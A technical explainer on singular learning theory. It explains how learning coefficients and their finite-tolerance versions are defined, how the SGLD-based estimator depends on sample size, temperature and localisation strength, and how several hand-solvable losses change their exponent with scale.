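# Learning coefficients measured at finite sample size and temperature

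## What is a learning coefficient, and what does its limit leave out?

The learning coefficient measures the complexity of a solution in a statistical model, such as a setting of a neural network's weights. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Classical statistics measures complexity by the number of parameters, which works badly for neural networks because two solutions in the same network can have the same loss but differ greatly in how many ways the weights can change without increasing it. The definition of the learning coefficient involves a limit that no measurement on a real network reaches.

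### Volume near a minimum

A model's d parameters form a vector w. The sample loss L_n(w) is the model's average negative log-likelihood on n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is the average over the distribution the examples come from. Negative log-likelihood covers both squared error and cross-entropy. A local minimum w* is a point with no nearby parameters of lower population loss. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) is how much higher the population loss is at w than at w*.

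For a loss tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of the set of parameters near w* whose excess loss is below ε. This volume is weighted by the prior, the probability distribution over parameters that a Bayesian starts from. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a description length. The number of bits needed to specify the low-loss set is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the whole neighbourhood's volume that the set occupies.

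The simplest case has two parameters and excess loss K = w₁² + w₂². The parameters with excess loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is V(ε) = πε. The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient λ, so here λ = 1. With d parameters and a loss that curves upward in every direction, the disc becomes a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is c ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Steepness affects only the constant c. If the loss in one direction becomes a hundred times steeper, the ellipsoid gets ten times thinner in that direction at every ε, but the exponent doesn't change.

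Statisticians call such models regular. Neural networks are not regular, and their minima tend to form connected sets. Four losses on a square where both parameters run from −1 to 1 (total area 4, uniform prior) show how much this matters:

| Excess loss K | Where K = 0 | Area with K < ε | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a point | πε | 0.0003 | 1 |
| w₁² | a line | 4 ε^(1/2) | 0.04 | 1/2 |
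| w₁² w₂² | two crossing lines | 4 ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 0.22 | 1/2 |
| w₁² w₂⁴ | two crossing lines | 8 ε^(1/4) − 4 ε^(1/2) | 0.76 | 1/4 |

As ε shrinks, the low-loss region shrinks only in directions where the loss rises. Around a line of minima, the region is a strip that gets thinner but keeps its length, so the flat direction adds nothing to λ. A direction where the loss rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a quadratic direction, because the region's width there scales as ε^(1/4), which shrinks more slowly than √ε.

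Crossings also add volume, because near a point where several lines of minima meet, the loss is a product of several small numbers and the low-loss region extends into the gaps between the lines. For example, three lines cross at the origin when K = w₁² w₂² (w₁ − w₂)². At distance r from the origin the loss is at most of order r⁶, so the low-loss region contains a disc of radius about ε^(1/6). The disc's area is of order ε^(1/3), far more than the area of order √ε in the strips along the lines, so λ drops to 1/3. With only two lines, the disc and the strips both have area of order √ε, and this tie produces the logarithm in the third row of the table.

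The general law, which Watanabe (2022) reviews in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, is that as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. In the regular case λ = d/2 and m = 1; for two crossing lines m = 2. The same λ is also the limit of log V(ε) / log ε. If V(ε) counts only a neighbourhood of w*, λ is the local learning coefficient of w*. In bits, when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance costs λ more bits.

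The proof uses a theorem of Hironaka from algebraic geometry. For any analytic loss, the theorem gives a change of variables after which K is locally a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element gains the factors u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). Each variable that appears in the product has a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of variables with that ratio. The definition also implies that when two losses depend on separate groups of parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. The table includes examples of both rules.

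Counting the curved directions is a tempting shortcut. It works if every direction is either quadratic or exactly flat: λ is then half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the crossing in the third row, though, the Hessian is zero. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory post, uses a minimum of this sort to show that the rank would assign zero effective dimensions to a model whose output plainly does depend on its parameters. ("RLCT", real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for λ.)

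### Why the tolerance goes to zero

A Bayesian learner computes its posterior over parameters by multiplying the prior by exp(−n L_n(w)) and normalising. Ignoring sampling noise, this reduces the weight of a parameter with excess loss K, relative to w*, by a factor exp(−nK). For K = 0.01, that factor is about 0.00005 with a thousand examples and e^(−1000) with a hundred thousand. Roughly speaking, only parameters with excess loss up to a modest multiple of 1/n keep any weight. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the exact minima, and the shape of the loss at ε → 0 determines how the learner behaves.

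There is a second reason, to do with coordinates. Lau and colleagues point out that V(ε) taken alone depends on an arbitrary ε and "has no intrinsic meaning". It also depends on how one writes the parameters down. A smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies the volume by something between two positive constants, and as ε → 0 no such bounded factor can alter the exponent. At a fixed ε it can. Take K = w² and substitute w = u + u³. With a uniform prior on w, the volume grows as ε^(1/2) at every scale. With a uniform prior on u, it grows as ε^(1/2) for small ε but only as ε^(1/6) once ε is well above 1. (Someone who carries the prior over to the new coordinates gets the same volumes as before, but people who compute plain volumes in weight space do not do that.)

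The link between volume and learning runs through the free energy, F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw, where φ is the prior. A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. To see where λ enters, replace L_n by L and sort the parameters by their excess loss. The integral becomes exp(−nL(w*)) times ∫ exp(−nε) dV(ε). Put the volume law into the second factor and substitute s = nε, and what comes out is a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the expansion

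F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

Watanabe proves this with sampling noise included, and the noise affects only L_n(w*) and the bounded remainder. The proof requires a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. This holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. For a regular model, the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, with its penalty of (d/2) log n. In a singular model, 2λ replaces d.

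So if two regions have equal loss and their coefficients differ by 1, the odds in favour of the simpler region grow in proportion to n. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ this way, to determine which of several equal-loss algorithms has the most posterior probability. When the losses differ, the outcome depends on the amount of data. Suppose one region's loss is lower by 0.001 but its coefficient is higher by 10. Its lower loss adds 0.001 n to the log odds in its favour, and its higher coefficient subtracts 10 log n. The simpler region therefore dominates until n reaches about 117,000, and the lower-loss region dominates after that. The theory's term for this switch is a phase transition.

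The consequence for generalisation takes one more line. The expected loss of the Bayesian prediction on a new example equals the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1 examples, as the derivation in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sets out. The increase in λ log n is about λ/n, so the expected loss is

L(w*) + λ/n + smaller terms

when w* is a global minimum and λ the coefficient of the whole model. A regular model with a thousand parameters pays 500/n above its best achievable loss, and a singular model of the same size with λ = 50 pays a tenth of that. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe λ as the rate at which additional data rule out parameters that no longer fit. All of this concerns predictions averaged over the posterior. For a single network that gradient descent has found, the connection is a conjecture.

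### Stopping before the limit

The theorems do not establish how much data is needed before the limit is a good guide. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, observe that most results in the field hold the number of parameters fixed while the sample grows, and so do not directly apply to models with more parameters than data. The limit also treats a nearly flat direction the same as a sharply curved one, provided its curvature is not exactly zero. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that λ is half the parameter count whenever the Hessian has full rank. A network with a million weights would therefore have λ = 500,000 even if 990,000 of the curvatures were a trillionth the size of the rest.

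*Singular learning theory*, a set of exercises, gives a one-parameter example in which the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w³, and the true parameter is w₀. The excess loss is K = ½(w³ − w₀³)². If w₀ = 0, then K = ½w⁶ and λ = 1/6. For any other w₀, however close to zero, λ = 1/2. Suppose w₀ = 0.1, so that the true mean is 0.001. At tolerances ε well above 5 × 10⁻⁷, the volume is practically the same as for w₀ = 0 and grows as ε^(1/6). The exponent 1/2 appears only below that tolerance. The standard error of a mean from n draws is 1/√n, so it takes about a million draws to begin to distinguish a mean of 0.001 from zero. With only ten thousand draws, the limiting value λ = 1/2 is still correct but does not describe how the learner behaves.

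Watanabe and Amari (2002), in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, studied the case where the true parameter is close to a singularity but not on it. In *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, Watanabe and Amari (2003) let the true distribution's distance from the singular distributions shrink in proportion to 1/n, so that the mismatch still matters as the sample grows. If each hidden unit had more than three input parameters, the Bayesian generalisation error was below that of the corresponding regular model for every true distribution. With three or fewer, it was higher than the regular model's for some true parameters, so the error near a singularity need not lie between the singular and regular cases.

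Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose simply not taking the limit. They define the effective coefficient at a stated tolerance,

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

which is the slope of the volume curve on logarithmic axes. As ε → 0 it tends to λ. In the example with w₀ = 0.1 it is close to 1/6 at ε = 0.005 and close to 1/2 at ε = 5 × 10⁻⁹.

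Their reason comes from interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. After a finite amount of training, a network implements some algorithm plus noise that is of no interest. In their example, a small transformer trained on modular addition, deleting certain parts improves the loss. Two such networks should count as the same solution if they behave identically once those parts are deleted. A tolerance about the size of the noise makes this possible, but the limit does not, because it depends only on parameter changes that leave the loss exactly at its minimum. They define an effective parameter count as 2λ(ε), using a loss that compares the network's outputs with its own original outputs instead of with the labels.

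This case for keeping ε finite is persuasive, but Bushnaq and colleagues offer it as a sketch and call the choice of ε an open problem. They suggest choosing ε to suit the research question. For several networks trained on the same task from different random seeds, for example, the spread between seeds might set the tolerance. The proposal also gives up the guarantee that the exponent is independent of coordinates.

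Estimates for real networks reflect λ(ε) rather than λ, because they come from sampling parameters around w* with a finite number of examples and at a finite temperature, a setting that controls how far above the minimum the samples sit. *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends such estimates as relevant to generalisation at a "finite level of granularity". A more critical post there, *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, analyses a singular model whose limit is known and concludes that the limit applies only when the amount of data is roughly exponential in the size of the model. On that view, a singularity is not the main thing that determines the measured value in any case of interest. The two positions are compatible, since an estimate can be informative about a network without being close to λ. To interpret an estimate,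 a reader needs to know which range of ε it reflects.

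## What does the estimator return at a finite sample size and temperature?

The usual estimator for neural networks, from Lau and colleagues, perturbs the trained weights at random and measures how much the loss goes up. The perturbed weights come from a localised tempered posterior, which has the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly this density favours low loss. The localisation strength γ controls a quadratic pull that keeps w near w*. The estimate is the mean rise in loss multiplied by nβ:

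λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

In practice, the average is over thousands of steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches of data with Gaussian noise added at each step. SGLD introduces sampling error, but even a perfect sampler would give an estimate that depends on n, β and γ.

A single quadratic direction shows why the estimator multiplies by nβ. Suppose the loss rises by ½hu² when the weights move a distance u, and ignore γ. The density of u is then Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh), so the mean rise in loss is ½h × 1/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ). The curvature h cancels because the variance of u shrinks in proportion as h grows. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 per direction and d/2 over all d directions, which is the learning coefficient of a regular model. In physics, this result is called the equipartition theorem.

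### Why β = 1/log n

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) introduced β = 1/log n to compute the free energy. Let F(β) be the free energy with L_n replaced by βL_n, so that F(1) is the ordinary free energy. The derivative of F(β) is the posterior mean of nL_n at inverse temperature β. Since F(0) = 0, F(1) equals the average of this posterior mean over β from 0 to 1. The posterior mean falls as β rises, so it equals F(1) at exactly one inverse temperature, β*.

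*Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) points out that finding β* for a given dataset is hard. For large n, the posterior mean of nL_n is roughly nL_n(w*) + λ/β, and the free energy is roughly nL_n(w*) + λ log n. These approximations agree at β = 1/log n, which can be used in place of β*. Subtracting nL_n(w*) from the posterior mean at this β and dividing by log n gives λ̂.

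The temperature 1/log n is therefore special for the free energy but not for λ. Watanabe's theorem covers any β = β₀/log n with β₀ a positive constant. In terms of the estimate, it gives

λ̂ = λ + U_n √(λβ/2) + a remainder of order β

where U_n is a random number that depends on the dataset. Its mean is zero, it becomes Gaussian as n grows, and its variance is below 1 if the model can represent the true distribution. In some models, including all regular ones, U_n is zero. Both error terms vanish as n → ∞, so the estimator is consistent.

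Convergence is slow because β shrinks only as 1/log n. Going from a thousand examples to a million reduces the noise term by a factor of √2. For a large network, this term is already small relative to λ. With λ = 1,000 and n = 100,000, its standard deviation is below 7. The remainder is a bigger concern because the theorem does not give the constant in front of β. In a model with hundreds of thousands of almost flat directions, the constant can be large enough that the remainder exceeds λ at any realistic n.

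The theorem also concerns a posterior over a compact set of parameters, without the pull towards w*. Lau and colleagues state that the same proof works for the localised version, with some coefficient in place of λ. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the local learning coefficient under conditions on γ that nobody had worked out when they wrote.

Researchers have since moved away from 1/log n. According to Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, they did so because SGLD behaves better at other inverse temperatures. Chen and Murfet justify the change by noting that the theorem allows β₀ ≠ 1. This is correct in the limit, but for any one n, every β equals β₀/log n for some β₀, so the theorem doesn't rule out any temperature or determine how far the estimate will be from λ. Chen and Murfet also describe the inverse temperature as a "resolution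 dial", and one can calculate the resolution at a given setting.

### Which excess losses the estimate reflects

Set sampling noise aside for now by replacing L_n with the population loss L, and let the prior φ stand in for the pull towards w*. Suppose also that no parameter allowed by the prior has lower loss than w*. Only the product t = nβ then matters. Write Z(t) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−tK(w)) dw. Differentiating log Z brings down a factor −K, so the mean excess loss is E[K] = −d log Z/dt, and the thermal coefficient is

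λ(t) = t E[K] = −d log Z / d log t

This is the value the estimator would return with no noise and a perfect sampler. To relate it to the effective coefficient λ(ε), sort the parameters by excess loss. The volume between ε and ε + dε is V′(ε) dε, so

E[K] = ∫ ε V′(ε) e^(−tε) dε / ∫ V′(ε) e^(−tε) dε

In the numerator, εV′(ε) equals λ(ε)V(ε), because λ(ε) is the slope of log V against log ε. In the denominator, integration by parts turns V′(ε) into tV(ε). The boundary terms vanish because V(0) = 0 and the exponential goes to zero at the other end. Multiplying by t gives

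λ(t) = ∫ λ(ε) V(ε) e^(−tε) dε / ∫ V(ε) e^(−tε) dε

This identity is exact. The estimator targets λ(t), a weighted average of the effective coefficient λ(ε), with weight V(ε)e^(−tε) at tolerance ε. The weights are positive, so λ(t) lies between the smallest and largest values of λ(ε).

The weight is the product of a rising volume and a falling exponential. It peaks where the two rates balance, at ε = λ(ε)/t. If V is proportional to ε^λ over the relevant range, the weight is a gamma distribution with its peak at λ/t, mean (λ + 1)/t and standard deviation √(λ + 1)/t, which is 1/√(λ + 1) of the mean.

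In high dimensions, the window sits well above 1/t, the loss at which exp(−tK) has dropped by a factor of e, because there are so many more parameters at higher loss. With λ = 1,000, moving from ε = 1/t to ε = 1,000/t multiplies the volume by 1,000^1,000, or 10^3,000, while the exponential falls by a factor of only about 10^434.

For n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n, β is 0.087 and t is about 8,690. The window then depends on λ as follows:

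| λ | Excess loss at the peak | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000115 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.00115 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.0115 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.115 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | 1% |

An estimate of 1,000 therefore reflects the shape of the loss at an excess of about 0.115. In a classifier, adding 0.115 to the loss multiplies the correct label's probability, geometrically averaged over examples, by 0.89, which makes the network visibly worse. With ten classes, guessing uniformly at random has a loss of 2.30, so an estimate of 10,000 would reflect networks whose excess loss is half that. Moving the window for λ = 1,000 down to 0.001 requires t = 1,000,000, or about 17 million examples at β = 1/log n.

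Finding the window doesn't require knowing λ in advance. The mean excess loss of the samples is λ(t)/t, and the weight also peaks there if λ(ε) is roughly constant nearby. Every run already computes this mean as E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) before multiplying it by nβ, so dividing a published estimate by its nβ recovers it.

When λ is in the hundreds or more, λ(t) averages over such a narrow window of ε that it is practically the effective coefficient at one tolerance. When λ is around 1, the window is broad, so a sharp change in λ(ε) shows up as a gradual change in λ(t). Most losses simple enough to solve by hand have λ around 1.

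### Learning capacity and a test from one run

How fast the estimate changes with t also follows from the samples. The derivative of E[K] with respect to t is −Var(K), the variance being taken over the tempered posterior. Applying the product rule to tE[K] gives

dλ(t)/d log t = λ(t) − t² Var(K)

The quantity t² Var(K) is called the learning capacity. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) gave it this name by analogy with heat capacity, treating sample size as the inverse temperature of a physical system and the loss as its energy. Heat capacity is the rate at which a system's energy rises with temperature. The learning capacity is the rate at which prediction improves with more data, multiplied by the square of the sample size. As the sample size grows, the learning capacity tends to λ.

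LaMont and Wiggins use a slightly different definition from the one above. They differentiate with respect to the number of examples and average over datasets, while Watanabe varies β on fixed data. LaMont and Wiggins discuss both approaches and prefer varying the sample size, partly because the energy is then the model's loss on unseen data. The two definitions coincide when there is no sampling noise.

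In one of their examples, the model is a Gaussian with an unknown mean in d dimensions, and the prior is a Gaussian that carries as much information as N₀ observations. After N observations, the learning capacity is (d/2)/(1 + N₀/N)². If the true mean is at the centre of the prior, the thermal coefficient at t = N is (d/2)/(1 + N₀/N). At N = N₀, the thermal coefficient is therefore half of its limit d/2, and the learning capacity is a quarter of it. The gap between them shows that the thermal coefficient is still rising.

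λ(t) and the learning capacity agree only where λ(t) is locally constant, so comparing them shows whether the estimate is changing with t. Both can be computed from the losses in one sampling run, without a second temperature: λ(t) is t times the mean excess loss, and the learning capacity is t² times the variance of the loss. If λ(t) is 1,000 and the learning capacity is 800, then λ(t) is rising at a rate of 200 per unit of ln t, so a 10% increase in t would raise the estimate by about 19. If the learning capacity is larger than λ(t), the estimate falls as t increases.

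The learning capacity can also be used to estimate λ. When computed with the sample loss, it equals β² times the variance of the total log-likelihood. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Imai (2019) proves that this quantity converges to λ when β is proportional to 1/log n. He tested it on a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to data from a single Gaussian, where λ is known to be 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the average estimate was 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000. The standard deviation across datasets was about 0.14 at both sizes, which is larger than the error in either average.

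The comparison is harder for a large network, partly because variances take many more samples to estimate precisely than means. With λ = 1,000 and 200 independent samples, the standard error is about 0.2% for the mean excess loss and 10% for the variance. Reducing the variance's standard error to 1% takes about 20,000 independent samples.

The other reason is that most implementations, including the one by Lau and colleagues, save time by reusing the loss on each small batch in place of L_n(w). Batch noise averages out of the mean but adds to the variance. At t = 8,690 and λ = 1,000, the true standard deviation of the loss between samples is 0.0036. If the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, a random batch of 500 adds noise of 0.045, which would inflate the learning capacity about 150 times. A usable test needs the loss over the whole dataset at each sampled point.

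Passing the test also gives no information about smaller ε. The earlier model with mean w³ and true parameter 0.1 passes at t = 1,000, where its thermal coefficient and learning capacity are both close to 1/6, a third of the limit. LaMont and Wiggins give a more extreme example, a Gaussian with variance 15 whose mean must be a whole number. Its learning capacity is 1/2 per dimension, as if the mean were continuous, while there are too few data to distinguish neighbouring whole numbers, and it drops to zero once there are enough to identify a single value.

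A failed test is more informative. If the learning capacity clearly differs from λ̂ and the sampler is working correctly, then the estimate is changing with t, and no argument from the limit can justify reading it as λ.

### The two roles of n

The sample size enters the estimate twice. It multiplies β to give t, and it also determines which function the sampler explores, because L_n is an average over one particular set of n examples. Watanabe's proof separates these effects. Write s = tK for the excess loss in units of 1/t. The exponent in the tempered posterior is then

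−s + √(βs) ξ

where ξ is a random function of the parameters, fixed by the dataset, whose typical size settles to a constant as n grows. The window depends on n and β only through t. The noise depends on β and does not shrink with n at fixed β.

Collecting more data without changing β therefore moves the window toward smaller excess losses but leaves the noise in the estimate about the same. Reducing the noise at a given scale requires raising n and lowering β so that t stays fixed.

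A regular model that can represent the true distribution shows the size of the effect. On average, nL_n is higher at the true parameter than at its own minimum by d/2. Samples from the tempered posterior are above the minimum by d/(2β) on average. With the true parameter as reference, the estimate thus has a mean of (d/2)(1 − β). Three settings with the same t of about 8,690 give very different results:

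| n | β | Mean estimate, as a fraction of d/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,690 | 1 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.087 | 0.913 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00087 | 0.999 |

At β = 1, where the samples come from the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the estimate averages zero. On average, the samples fit the training data as well as the true parameter does, because they also fit the noise in that data.

In a real experiment, the reference point is the trained network rather than the true parameter. For a regular model, using the minimum of L_n as the reference point removes the error completely, and the estimate is d/2 at all three settings. In singular models, nL_n can drop by much more than d/2 between the true parameter and the minimum, and Watanabe warns against substituting one for the other when computing the free energy. The substitution matters less for λ̂ because β multiplies the difference. Lau and colleagues compared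 the two reference points on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activations and a known learning coefficient, and saw no harm from using the trained weights.

Learning capacity is also noisy at β = 1, where it equals half the "effective number of parameters" used in Bayesian statistics. Imai cites Watanabe's result that learning capacity at β = 1 generally converges to λ plus an extra term. In the mixture experiment with 1,000 examples, it averaged 0.786, and its standard deviation between datasets was 0.27, about double the standard deviation at β = 1/log n.

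With fewer examples than parameters, L_n can have a different shape from L. Consider linear regression with 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples. The population loss curves upward in every direction, so λ = 5,000. The sample loss can curve in at most 1,000 directions, because each example constrains one combination of weights. The estimate around a minimum of L_n therefore can't exceed 500 at any β. The window identity still holds if V(ε) is the volume defined by L_n, but the definition of λ uses the volume defined by L.

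### How localisation changes the volume

The pull towards w* enters the calculation in the same place as the prior. With γ switched on, every identity above holds if V(ε) is replaced by

V_γ(ε) = ∫ exp(−(γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²) dw, over all w with K(w) < ε

The estimator weights a parameter at distance r from w* by exp(−γr²/2), so it estimates how this weighted volume scales. The weighting depends on the coordinates because r is ordinary distance in weight space.

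If the loss is quadratic with curvatures h₁, …, h_d, the integrals have a closed form:

λ(t) = ½ Σ t h_i / (t h_i + γ)

A direction contributes 1/2 if its curvature is well above γ/t and almost nothing if its curvature is well below. At t = 8,690 this threshold is about 0.0001 for γ = 1 and 0.01 for γ = 100. In a quadratic region, the directions' shortfalls from 1/2 add up to (γ/2) E‖w − w*‖², which is exactly how much γ lowers the estimate. This quantity is the average of the pull term over the samples, so it can be computed by recording their distances from w*.

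The pull lowers the contribution more in directions that are flatter than quadratic, because samples spread further along them. At t = 8,690 and γ = 100, a direction with loss ½u² contributes 0.494 instead of 0.5, and one with loss u⁴ contributes 0.18 instead of 0.25. A strong pull therefore hides the degeneracy that distinguishes singular models from regular ones. Lau and colleagues warn that a large γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss, and they recommend values between 1 and 10 for difficult cases.

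When the pull is weak, V_γ also includes minima some distance from w*, because the Gaussian weight never reaches zero. For K = w₁²w₂⁴ and w* = (0, 1), the loss near w* is approximately w₁², so the local learning coefficient is 1/2. But the line w₂ = 0, where the coefficient is 1/4, is only a distance 1 away. At t = 8,690 the thermal coefficient is about 0.24 with γ = 1 and just under 0.5 with γ = 100. The stronger pull gives the right local answer here, but it suppresses quartic directions elsewhere, so no single γ suits both cases.

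For any fixed γ, the influence of distant minima grows with t. The weight exp(−γr²/2) stays the same, while the advantage of a minimum with a smaller coefficient grows as a power of t. The advantage of a region whose loss is lower than L(w*) grows exponentially in t, so the samples eventually move there, which can make λ̂ negative. The conjecture about the localised estimator needs conditions on γ because sending t to infinity with γ fixed does not, in general, isolate w*.

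The threshold γ/t also affects experiments that vary only β. Raising β at fixed γ lowers the threshold, so more directions count toward λ(t), even if the loss is perfectly quadratic and has no change of exponent. The learning capacity helps detect this. A quadratic direction exactly at the threshold contributes 1/4 to λ(t) but only 1/8 to the learning capacity, so when many directions are partly suppressed, the learning capacity is visibly smaller than λ(t).

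## How does the exponent change with scale in losses solvable by hand?

Some losses are simple enough that the effective coefficient λ(ε) has an exact formula, and they show what makes it change.

### A small quadratic term

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate λ(ε) with a loss in one parameter, K = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴, so the crossover is around ε = c⁴. Well above it, the quartic term dominates, V is about 2ε^(1/4) and the exponent is 1/4. Well below it, the quadratic term dominates, V is about 2√ε/c and the exponent is 1/2. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4) and the small-ε volume as 2√ε/c². Both are slips. For c = 0.1, the printed crossover would be at 0.56 instead of 0.0001.)

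Solving K = ε for w² gives the whole curve:

λ(ε) = ¼ (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴))

For c = 0.1, the exponent is 0.251 at ε = 1, 0.362 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.500 at ε = 10⁻⁸. The change is gradual, since ε has to fall by a factor of about 7,000 for the exponent to go from within 0.01 of 1/4 to within 0.01 of 1/2.

The limit is 1/2 for any nonzero c, but the amount of data needed to get near it depends heavily on c. The estimator reaches the crossover at t ≈ 1/c⁴. At β = 1/log n, this takes about 117,000 examples for c = 0.1 and about 2.1 billion for c = 0.01.

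With many parameters, the crossover also appears at a much larger total excess loss. For a sum of 1,000 such losses, each with its own parameter and c = 0.1, the integral Z(t) is a product of 1,000 identical factors, so the thermal coefficients add exactly at every t. (The exponents λ(ε) generally add only in the limit.) At t = 10,000 each parameter contributes 0.367, for a total of 367, roughly halfway between the quartic value of 250 and the limit of 500. The mean excess loss is then 367/10,000, or about 0.037, which is hundreds of times larger than the crossover loss of 0.0001 from the one-parameter formula.

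### A second region of minima

An exponent can also fall as ε shrinks. Suppose the volume is

V(ε) = ε + 10⁻³ ε^(1/4)

The exponent can change with scale when a loss has two separate sets of minima at the same height. In one example, the first set is the bottom of a round bowl in two parameters, K = π(w₁² + w₂²), where the region with loss below ε has area ε. The second set is a line of length 1, and the loss at distance u from the line is (2000u)⁴. The region with loss below ε around the line is a strip of width ε^(1/4)/1000.

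At ε = 1 the bowl has a thousand times the area of the strip. But the bowl shrinks faster as ε decreases, so the two areas are equal at ε = 10⁻⁴, and below that the strip is larger. The effective coefficient is the average of the bowl's exponent, 1, and the strip's, 1/4, weighted by area. It falls from 0.999 at ε = 1 to 0.625 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.251 at 10⁻⁸.

Comparing this with c²w² + w⁴ gives a rule for the direction of change. When two terms add to the loss, a parameter has to keep both of them small, so the volume is roughly the smaller of two power laws. As ε → 0, the smaller one is the one with the larger exponent. When there are two regions, a parameter can be in either, so the volume is the sum of two power laws, and the one with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. **Added loss terms therefore raise the exponent as ε shrinks, and added regions lower it.**

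This is consistent with theorems about the limit. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) states that increasing the loss cannot lower λ and increasing the prior density cannot raise it. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) explains that λ for a set of minima is the smallest value at any point in the set. One extra minimum with a low coefficient can therefore determine the limiting λ for the entire model, even if the volume near it is negligible at every tolerance an experiment reaches.

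The change is more abrupt when the exponents are further apart. In the bowl-and-strip example, ε has to fall by a factor of 350 for the bowl's share of the volume to go from 90% to 10%. If the exponents differed by 100, as they easily could in a large network, a fall of about 4% would be enough.

The learning capacity, t² Var(K), is sensitive to such a change. When the sampler spends equal time in two regions whose exponents differ by D, the difference in their typical losses adds D²/4 to the learning capacity. This term is 0.14 for the bowl and strip and 2,500 when D = 100. LaMont and Wiggins also found solvable models in which the learning capacity exceeds its limiting value at finite sample sizes.

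All this assumes that the sampler moves between the regions. SGLD started in the bowl may never reach a strip a thousandth of a unit wide. Its estimate would then be 1 at every t, which is correct for the local coefficient of the bowl but not for the model as a whole.

The rule covers one crossover at a time, but some models combine both effects. Kurumadani analyzes a model that picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it twice. If both coins are in fact fair, the excess loss is θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ to leading order, where θ₁ shifts the average bias and θ₂ moves the coins apart. This gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

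Suppose the coins' true probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.6. To leading order, the quartic term becomes 8(θ₂² − 0.01)², which has minima at θ₂ = 0.1 and θ₂ = −0.1, separated by a ridge of height 0.0008. There are two minima because the labels on the coins are interchangeable. Both are regular, so λ = 1. The thermal coefficient is about 0.7 at t = 100, peaks at about 1.08 near t = 4,000, and then falls to 1. It overshoots because the volume drops quickly as the tolerance falls below the top of the ridge. So a value measured partway through a crossover can lie outside the range between the two exponents, which here are 3/4 and 1.

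### Lines of minima that cross

For the two crossing lines of K = w₁²w₂², the low-loss area on the unit square is √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), a quarter of the area on the larger square used earlier. Differentiating its logarithm gives

λ(ε) = ½ [1 − 1/(1 + ½ log(1/ε))]

The limit is 1/2, but even at ε = 10⁻⁶ the effective coefficient is only 0.437. The three examples compare as follows:

| ε | c²w² + w⁴, c = 0.1 | V = ε + 10⁻³ε^(1/4) | w₁²w₂² |
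|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 10⁻² | 0.262 | 0.977 | 0.349 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.362 | 0.625 | 0.411 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.495 | 0.273 | 0.437 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.500 | 0.251 | 0.451 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The exponents in the first two columns approach their limits once ε is far enough below the crossover. The third column has no crossover, and its exponent comes within 0.01 of the limit only when ε falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which no sampler can reach.

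The slow approach comes from the factor (log 1/ε)^(m−1) in the volume law. Taking the slope with that factor included gives

λ(ε) ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(1/ε)

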